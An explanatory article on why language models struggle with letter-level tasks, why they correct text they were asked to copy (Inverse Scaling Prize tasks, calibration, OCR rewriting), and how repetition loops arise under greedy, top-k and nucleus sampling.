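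Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) When the models counted how many times a letter occurred in a word, the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.048. The true count mattered much more, at −0.307, with models tending to make more mistakes when the letter occurred more often.

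Part of this may come from guessing. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters. The correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and they took the most probable next token as the model's answer. Accuracy was close to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" nearly every time, so they would look competent whenever the correct count was 1.

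The weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause either. It compares words split into few tokens with words split into several, and in both cases the model receives tokens instead of letters. The number of letters in a single token may matter instead. In the tasks about position, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and for GPT-4o the length of that token had the strongest correlation with accuracy of all the properties tested.

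*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a different method. It tested eight open models on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English, because random letters rarely form common sequences. Scores on the two kinds of input differed clearly in 25 comparisons, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them. If familiarity determined the scores, the models would have done better on words like "strawberry", which they had seen thousands of times, than on strings like "xqfbjtkwme", which they had never seen.

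Larni and colleagues also found that when models had to give the length of an English word without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with that many tokens are also long, and length made all of Uzan and Pinter's tasks harder too, so this result does not necessarily contradict theirs. The comparison with random strings is more informative because it holds length fixed.

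### Knowing the letters and using them

A model can fail to reverse a word because it hasn't learned the word's spelling, or because it has learned the spelling but not a procedure for reversing it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that some fairly small models had learned the spelling of most tokens. They showed four models three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then asked for the spelling of other single tokens. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% completely correctly, while Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9% correctly.

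Hiraoka and Inui also looked for where the models store this knowledge. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which its successive layers then transform. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify a token's letters from these numbers. For three of the four models, a probe could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time. Later letters were harder to identify from the embedding, and became reliably readable only in the higher layers, while the model was spelling out the token and had already written the earlier letters.

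If spelling works this way, reversing a word starts with the hardest letter, because the model has to write the last letter without first writing the ones that lead up to it.

Probes also show that storing a letter and outputting it are separate steps. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) first probed words inside neutral sentences such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In all 16 open models they tested, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters, beyond what could be inferred from its length or its unordered set of letters. For the last letter, about 73% of this information was already in the embedding. This is slightly at odds with Hiraoka and Inui's result, though the last letter of a word is a different target from, say, the fourth letter of a token.

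Acharya and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the last letter. A second signal appeared in the late layers, at the position where the answer was due, and it grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this position held less information about the last letter than the word's tokens did, but in Phi-4, with 14 billion, it held more. Stored letter information didn't grow reliably with size. Larger models seem to be better mainly at moving the letter to the answer position, although Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal reflects real computation or only a format that is easier for a probe to read.

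Datta and colleagues make a bolder claim about counting. They report that the correct count is readable inside the model, and that a few components in the last layers then lower its probability in favour of a wrong answer. Their evidence for this second step comes from experiments in which swapping internal values between prompts changed the output. The evidence that the count is readable is weaker, because a probe can seem to detect a count when it has only detected something correlated with it, such as the length of the word. Acharya and colleagues found that their own counting probes showed nothing beyond such correlations until they chose words that removed them.

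### Putting the letters into the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to give the model the spelling of every token. They average the usual embedding of a token *t* with a second one computed from its characters:

$$e(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{token}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}\right)$$

Here $b_i$ is the *i*th byte of the token (for English, the *i*th letter), and each byte value has its own embedding. $R_i$ rotates that embedding by an amount that depends on *i*, so an "r" in second place gets a slightly different vector from an "r" in third. The constant α keeps the two halves similar in size.

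They trained pairs of models from scratch on identical data, one with the extra letters and one without. The largest had about 800 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. With three examples in the prompt, these were its scores:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With letters added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0.0% | 0.0% |

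When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified model answered 3. Counting improved more than the other tasks, which makes sense because the formula adds up the embeddings of a token's letters, so a token with two r's contains two copies of the "r" embedding.

When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". A reversal that misplaced a letter would have produced something like "tahew", so the models had not even begun to reverse the word. GPT-2 copied in much the same way in the Turking Test.

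Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word requires a procedure as well as access to its letters. That is probably right, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than the score of zero suggests. They tested only 100 words, so a success rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed. Even with the extra letters, the model named the letter at a given position only 16.2% of the time, so it still identified letters poorly. The change also affects only the model's input. The output is still ordinary tokens, and the new embeddings don't help the model choose the ones that spell "taehw".

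The results so far support each explanation for different models. T5-small was trained to reverse words and still failed on unfamiliar tokens, so it did not know their letters. Llama 3 8B can spell nearly all its tokens when asked, so if it fails to reverse one, it more likely does not know how to carry out the reversal. Nobody ran the probes on GPT-3 in 2020 that would distinguish between the two explanations. It solved 40% of the easier anagrams, so it knew at least enough about letters to recognise a word from its ends when the middle was scrambled.

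### Letters in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the leading chatbots answered the standard "strawberry" question correctly, but they could still fail when it was changed slightly. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini after only a few attempts. One prompt misspelled "strawberry" with an extra "r", and another used a made-up word. The researchers suspect that companies had trained their models on the famous question.

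Current models can count far more than three r's. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and measured how far each could count before it was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5's was 317, and the highest was 627. Past its limit, a model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of counts. One frontier model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs, so these models don't apply a general rule that works on any symbol.

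Written reasoning didn't raise the limit. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change was zero, although reasoning used over 200 times as many tokens. They argue that notes don't help with identical items because a note can't identify any one of them. Letters in a word are easier. A model can write "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", which turns three tokens into ten separate letters, and then work along the list. To reverse a word, the model can therefore separate the letters itself, as Huang and colleagues did for it with hyphens.

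SyntaxBench's results for open models of up to 32 billion parameters are mixed on whether written reasoning helps. When asked for the length of words of six or more tokens, the models were right 46.2% of the time without written reasoning and 75% with it, though not all the models ran in both modes. On the task closest to reversal, deciding whether a string reads the same in both directions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without reasoning on the tasks it had nearly mastered. On a harder task, finding the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model got 6.75% right.

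A model can avoid the problem by writing code. In the programming language Python, "strawberry"[::-1] gives the word backwards, and "strawberry".count("r") gives 3. The model only has to copy the word into the program, which it can do token by token without knowing its letters, and the program works on characters when it runs.

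## Why did models correct text they were told to copy?

Models often corrected misspelled words they were told to copy. Copying should be one of their easiest tasks, because a model can copy a word token by token without working out its letters. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 fixing a typo in a sentence it was told to repeat. Larger models tended to make this mistake more often than smaller ones, although most abilities improve with size.

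The usual explanation is that the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. The prompt contains the misspelled word and a request to copy it, but the model's parameters favour the usual spelling because they come from training on a huge amount of mostly correctly spelled text. The model's expectation before it takes account of the prompt is called its prior.

### Weighing the prompt against the prior

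In an invented example, a model has to copy the sentence "She recieved the letter." It has written "She" and must now choose between "recieved" and "received". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{recieved} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{received} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{recieved})}{P(\text{received})} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{recieved})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{received})}$$

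The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and it is very small because the misspelling is rare. The second is the strength of the evidence in the prompt. It is large because a request to copy "recieved" comes before "recieved" much more often than before "received".

Suppose a small model has learned English spelling only roughly, so its prior favours "received" by 20 to 1. The prompt favours "recieved" by 100 to 1. Dividing 100 by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1 that the model copies the error, as instructed. A larger model has learned spelling better, and its prior favours "received" by 500 to 1. With the same prompt, the odds are 5 to 1 that it corrects the word.

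| Model | Prior for "received" | Evidence for "recieved" | Chance of copying correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 83% |
| Larger, with a stronger prior | 500 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 17% |
| Larger still, and better at using the prompt | 500 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 | 91% |

With greedy decoding, the small model would always copy the word correctly and the larger one never would, even though the larger one predicts ordinary English better. The last row shows that this can reverse again if a model also gets better at using the prompt. Whether size helps therefore depends on which of the two numbers grows faster.

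In principle, the prior shouldn't matter when a task has only one right answer. If a request for an exact copy were never followed by a corrected word, that evidence would rule out the correction, however high its prior probability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that models learn the evidence imperfectly, so wrong answers keep some probability and the prior affects which answer the model gives. They claim only that models should behave as if they used Bayes' rule, not that they actually calculate with it.

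A base model may also have a good reason to treat the evidence as weak. Web pages presumably contain many misspelled sentences followed by corrections, for example in spelling exercises, and a prompt with a typo can look like the start of such a pair.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse as they get larger or are trained with more compute. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, received 99 entries and gave prizes of $5,000 to 11 of them. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, so the organisers also ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the failures weren't specific to GPT-3.

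Four of the winning tasks set a simple instruction against a more probable continuation.

| Task | Examples | What the model has to do | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Repeat a sentence containing "will follow prios over directions" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | 936 | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
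| Pattern Match Suppression | 1,428 | Continue "A, B, A, B, A," but end unexpectedly | A | B |
| Repetitive Algebra | 1,000 | Solve an equation after nine examples with the answer 39 and one with the answer 35 | 39 | 35 |

Each model chose between two answers instead of writing its own. The organisers counted the answer it gave the higher probability as its choice, so guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers checked at least 50 examples of each task and agreed with the official answer every time.

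In the Resisting Correction task, the prompt first shows a few sentences with exact copies, then a sentence with something odd in it, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. Small models usually copied the odd word, and larger ones failed more often. In several families of models, performance improved again at the largest sizes, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest.

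Instruction tuning made the problem worse in some cases. Performance fell more steeply with size in GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned on highly rated outputs, and in Anthropic models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, because the tuning is supposed to make models follow instructions. They did not test the cause, but one possibility is that people rarely give high ratings to replies with spelling mistakes, so tuning strengthens the prior for clean text. The result for Anthropic's models is less certain, because Anthropic tuned them on dialogues and the organisers did not format the prompts as dialogues.

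Memo Trap resembles the request for sentences that end in "house", but it needs no planning, because the required word comes next. It is difficult because the model has memorised the proverb. Most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. This fits the explanation based on priors, since larger models memorise more of their training text.

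In **Pattern Match Suppression**, the prompt sets up a pattern and asks the model to break it, so the tempting answer comes from the prompt itself. Models are very good at continuing patterns, partly because of components called induction heads. Nearly all the models scored close to zero, far worse than guessing. The smallest models in most families did slightly better, perhaps because they were worse at detecting the pattern. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and the tuned versions of GPT-3 scored above zero, so tuning may have helped with this task even though it hurt copying. The word "unexpectedly" in the prompt is vague, but people had no trouble with it.

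In the published example of Repetitive Algebra, the final equation has the same numbers as one of the solved equations, so a model could get it right by copying that equation's answer, 39. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models did worse as they got larger, while Google's PaLM improved and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to recency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever came last. A small model that copies the most common answer gets 39, and a larger one that copies the most recent answer gets 35.

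### Recent and common answers in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had already found recency bias in GPT-3 (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021). They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and asked it to label another. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

When three positive examples came first and a negative one last, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. On factual questions with four solved examples, it also repeated the last example's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, compared with 8.5 points for the first example's answer.

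GPT-3 also favoured common words. When it sorted descriptions into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a category had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the category's name appeared on the web. This is the effect of a prior, since the popularity of the word "book" has no bearing on whether a particular description is of a book.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which measures the bias with an input that has no content. They kept the prompt and its examples but replaced the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, leaving 38.2% for "Negative". The correction divides the probability of each label by its probability for the empty input:

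$$\text{score}(\text{label}) = \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{examples, review})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{examples, "N/A"})}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". The scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative". The bias depends on the examples and their order, so it has to be measured again for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of three empty inputs.

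Calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news stories by topic. In some tests, the small model with calibration beat the largest one without it by up to 19.3 points. Calibration adds no information about the task, so the small model must already have distinguished the inputs better than its answers showed. With one prompt for film reviews, requiring a probability of 68% instead of 50% to answer "Positive" would have given 94% accuracy.

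Calibration doesn't help much when there is little bias to remove. On film reviews with eight examples, the largest model scored 95.6% without it and 95.3% with it. An empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether one text follows from another. If "N/A" stands in for both texts, they are identical, so the model may reasonably answer that one follows from the other. The correction then treats this answer as a bias and makes the model less likely to give it on real inputs.

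### Do larger models recover?

Before the full results of the Inverse Scaling Prize came out, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google questioned whether the trends would continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell with model size and then rose again, which they call U-shaped scaling. Scores kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

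These are the scores on the four tasks above. The last column shows the largest model's score when the prompt included an additional solved example.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, extra example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.4% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 57.8% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 24.4% |
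| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | 89.6% |

McKenzie and colleagues replied that scores can rise as models get larger and still be low. On Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest, and on Memo Trap it also did worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues say much the same, so the two groups agree about the numbers. The results show that a trend among smaller models is a poor guide to how larger ones will perform.

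In another of the winning tasks, models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contained a command, such as a request to list the seven dwarves, without obeying it. As models grew, they first improved because they learned to copy, then got worse because they began to obey the command.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as reciting the proverb. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They call this speculative and did not test it. Their explanation doesn't fit Resisting Correction very well, because the smallest model scored 92.6% and so could already do the real task. The explanation based on priors fits better. In that explanation, the smallest model has only a weak prior about spelling to overcome, the next one has a stronger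 prior, and the largest is also better at using the prompt.

The effect of an extra example also supports this, since the example strengthens the evidence in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that three families of models improved on Resisting Correction with the first additional examples, then got worse with the largest numbers of examples. Neither explanation predicts this decline.

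Models did better on some tasks when they wrote out their reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested prompts that gave the same solved example with and without an explanation of its answer. With the explanation, the largest PaLM model wrote out its own reasoning, and its score rose from 65.9% to 82.5% on Memo Trap and from 0.2% to 52.2% on Pattern Match Suppression. The comparison isn't exact, because the model wrote its answer freely when it reasoned and otherwise chose between two options.

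### When the right answer is improbable

If the prior affects copying, it should also affect other tasks with a single right answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, including ciphers, sorting and counting. For several tasks, they prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The first set contained probable sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical, which turned this example into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, improbable set, they shuffled most of the words in the second set's sentences.

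The method for solving each task is the same whichever sentence is the answer, but GPT-4's accuracy was very different:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in the rot-13 cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. People use it on web forums to hide spoilers.

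Tokenization doesn't easily explain these gaps. Two of the tasks involve moving whole words, which doesn't require access to their letters. The cipher does, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

The result for swapping articles is harder to interpret than the others because the input is almost the same as the answer, so an improbable answer always comes with an improbable input. For the cipher, McCoy and colleagues had checked that the coded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets. For swapping articles, they ran further experiments and concluded that the answer, rather than the input, was probably what mattered.

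Another of their experiments comes closest to copying text with a typo. They took probable sentences and changed one word to a similar but implausible one, such as "own" to "owl" or "others" to "otters", then encoded the sentences in rot-13. When decoding them, both models produced the usual word more often than the one in the text. The models were replacing unlikely words with likely ones, even when the unlikely word was spelled correctly.

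The prior had even more influence when a model was bad at the cipher. GPT-4 decoded 82% of probable sentences when the letters were shifted by one place and 76% when shifted by three, but only 2% when shifted by two. Shifts of one and three are common in articles about ciphers. On a shift of ten, which is rare, GPT-4 sometimes wrote an unrelated famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that can't read the message has almost no evidence about what it says, so it relies on what text is probable in general.

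McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and say that better ones could raise the scores. They claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models to produce than probable ones, not that they are impossible.

### Reasoning models

A model that works through a cipher one letter at a time should depend less on its prior, because each step has a simple answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words this way. The answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Writing out the steps helped a lot, but accuracy still varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was.

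GPT-4 solved the same puzzle almost perfectly when the letters were replaced with numbers. It could therefore do the calculation, and something about letters and words caused the errors. A sequence of numbers has no usual spelling, so the prior has less influence on the answer, though the model also doesn't need to recall the order of the alphabet in the number version.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the tasks from *Embers of Autoregression* in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, which suggests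 that those cases were harder for it.

Reasoning did more to close the gap between common and rare tasks. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters only 3% of the time, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. A gap reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

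McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prior still matters in a reasoning model. The model generates its reasoning as text, so the reasoning also tends towards probable words. And if the model generates several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long each model reasoned. All three improved on Resisting Correction when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o4-mini and o3 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Pattern Match Suppression, and most of the models were nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra however long they reasoned.

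These experiments changed the amount of reasoning, not the size of the model, so they don't settle whether the contest's original trends would continue. They show that longer reasoning usually helps a model follow the prompt on these tasks, or at least does no harm.

### Copying from images in 2026

Models that transcribe documents now have the same problem. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) made images of pages with about 5% of the characters altered and asked 15 systems to extract the text. In one version, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They counted how often each system wrote the original word instead of the scrambled one on the page.

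| System | Scrambled English words restored |
|---|---|
| Traditional text-recognition programs | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% |

The prompt did not say to keep errors, and a person asked to type up a page might fix the typos too, so restoring a word is less clearly a failure here than it was in Resisting Correction.

Lee and colleagues attribute the rewriting to the models' priors about language, which traditional programs lack. They expected models specialised in transcription to have weaker priors than general ones, but olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model, restored the most words, and Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, restored none. The strength of the prior therefore can't be the only cause. As in the "recieved" example, it also matters how well the model uses its evidence, in this case the image.

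Models were more likely to correct scrambled words that still resembled the original. Lee and colleagues examined a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, layer by layer, and found that it restored a word only when its internal representation of the scrambled version stayed close to that of the original. It restored up to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

Corrections are a particular problem in historical documents, where the original spelling may be of interest. In tests on old documents from Uruguay, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that the same model could correct some spelling mistakes and leave others, so a reader with only the transcript can't tell which spellings are the writer's own. A traditional program, docTR, did not appear to correct spelling, but it sometimes misread the letters.

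## How does a model get stuck repeating itself?

Early models repeated their own sentences without being asked, even though they often failed to copy a sentence on request. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model part of an article about a crater on the Moon. Using greedy decoding, the model wrote a sentence about the crater's age, followed by "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." It then repeated the second sentence over and over. The probability of the word "located" rose with almost every repetition.

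### How often GPT-2 fell into loops

Holtzman and colleagues measured how the decoding method affects repetition. They gave a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 model up to the first 40 tokens of web pages. With each method, the model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row.

| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
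|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| 40 most probable tokens | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| 640 most probable tokens | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop nearly three times out of four. Beam search looks better than it is, because wider beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for a loop. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt. The strict definition of a loop also excludes those in which a word changes from copy to copy, so the true rates are probably higher.

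### Probable text and human text

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(x_1 \dots x_n)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 12.38 means that GPT-2 gave the tokens of human text an average probability (geometric mean) of 1/12.38, or about 8%. For greedy text the average was 1/1.50, or about 67%. When these averages are multiplied over 200 tokens, GPT-2 assigns a greedy passage about 10<sup>183</sup> times the probability of a human one.

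GPT-2 gave the loops a higher probability than the text people write, so greedy decoding didn't produce them by missing better text with a higher probability.

This can happen even when a model's probabilities are right. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Human writing also contains many improbable word choices. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so text that always continues with the most predictable word won't resemble human writing.

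GPT-2's probabilities were inaccurate, however. Random samples from a perfect predictor would have the same average perplexity as human text, but GPT-2's samples had a higher perplexity, 22.73. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have too much. If each token has a 5% chance of coming from the tail, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tail tokens. One GPT-2 sample included a made-up creature called the "umidauda".

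Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, tested whether loops depend on how much freedom a task allows. They trained models to produce full English translations from German and Chinese sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length. A model given only the first tenth of a sentence has to make up most of the translation, so it has more good answers to choose from than a model given the whole sentence.

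Beam search produced almost no excess repetition with whole sentences, but it produced more as the sentences got shorter. Random samples from the same models showed no excess repetition at any length. The architecture and the English text stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that loops are concentrated in a model's most probable outputs and that open-ended tasks make them worse.

### Each copy makes the next one likelier

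These results don't explain how one copy leads to the next. To find out, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times and measured the probability their model gave to every token in every copy. Since they supplied the text, the decoding method didn't affect the result. The model had 750 million parameters, about as many as Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2, and was trained on Wikipedia.

Their main measure is the average token probability. For a sentence with *L* tokens that has already appeared *n* times, it is

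$$TP_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_l \mid n \text{ copies},\ x_1 \dots x_{l-1})$$

They also calculated the rate of increase, which is the share of tokens that were more probable than in the sentence's first appearance. It was already above 90% after one earlier copy. Both measures rose as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. So did the share of tokens that had become more probable and were now the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would write.

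The first copy had no text before it, so some of the initial rise could come simply from adding context. But Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with strings of random tokens, where the earlier copy is the only useful context.

Repeating a sentence raised its probability more if the sentence was more probable to begin with. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to repetition, because it writes probable sentences and then picks the most probable continuation.

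Larger models have the same tendency. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found strong self-reinforcement in every model they tested, across two families and sizes from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even random strings reached a probability close to 1 when repeated, although the effect on such strings had been weaker in Xu and colleagues' smaller model.

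Suppose a model writes "The library is open to the public." This sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each token has the same probability, and that this probability rises with each copy already in the text. The chance of another full copy is that probability raised to the eighth power.

| Copies so far | Probability of each token | Chance of another full copy |
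|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 92% |

With greedy decoding, one copy of a sentence is enough to start an endless loop. Each token in the sentence then has a probability of 0.70, so no other token can be more likely.

A model that samples from the full probabilities will usually escape the loop early. After the first copy, it has only about a 2% chance of going on to a fifth. If it does, and the probability stays at 0.99, it will write about twelve more copies on average before it stops repeating. Even with sampling, then, a loop becomes harder to escape the longer it continues. The same effect may have kept GPT-2 copying its input in the Turking Test.

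### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Sampling prevents most loops because it sometimes picks a token other than the most likely one before the pattern is established. Its main drawback is that it can also pick from the tail, the low-probability tokens whose estimated probabilities are unreliable. Two common methods cut off the tail.

Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of tokens *V* for which

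$$\sum_{x \in V} P(x \mid \text{context}) \ge p$$

It then divides each remaining probability by the set's total.

In the earlier example, the possible next words after "She poured the tea into the" were "cup" at 0.50, "pot" at 0.30, "sink" at 0.15 and "piano" at 0.05. If *p* is 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps "cup", "pot" and "sink" and drops "piano", because the first two add up to only 0.80 and "sink" brings the total to 0.95. Dividing each remaining probability by 0.95 gives "cup" 0.53, "pot" 0.32 and "sink" 0.16. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2 would keep only "cup" and "pot", at 0.625 and 0.375.

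Nucleus sampling and top-*k* sampling differ most when the number of sensible continuations changes. After "The capital of France is", one token may have a probability of 0.97. Nucleus sampling keeps only that token, while top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 also keeps 39 poor ones. After "She opened the box and found a", hundreds of nouns would make sense, and top-*k* sampling with the same *k* discards most of them. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually contained between one and a thousand tokens.

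In these experiments, nucleus sampling was narrowly the best method overall. It scored 0.97 on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, compared with 0.94 for top-*k* sampling with *k* = 640. Text from both methods contained about as many loops as human text.

Sampling can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will sometimes pick one of those two instead.

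Nucleus sampling also works badly at high temperatures. Common software applies the temperature first, which flattens the probabilities, so many more tokens are needed to reach the total *p*. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that, at one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of allowed tokens from 4 to 51,845. Across ten models, text sampled this way was nonsense from the first paragraph.

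### The point of no escape

Cutting off the tail can also make a loop permanent. In the library example, each token of the sentence has a probability of 0.90 once the text contains two copies of it. With *p* = 0.9, the nucleus contains only that token, so nucleus sampling discards every alternative. The model will repeat the sentence until it reaches the length limit, as it would with greedy decoding.

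Chen and Wang (2026) proved in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that, for any *p* above 0.5, a position in the loop is locked exactly when the probability of the repeated token reaches *p*. The model can escape the loop as long as at least one position is unlocked.

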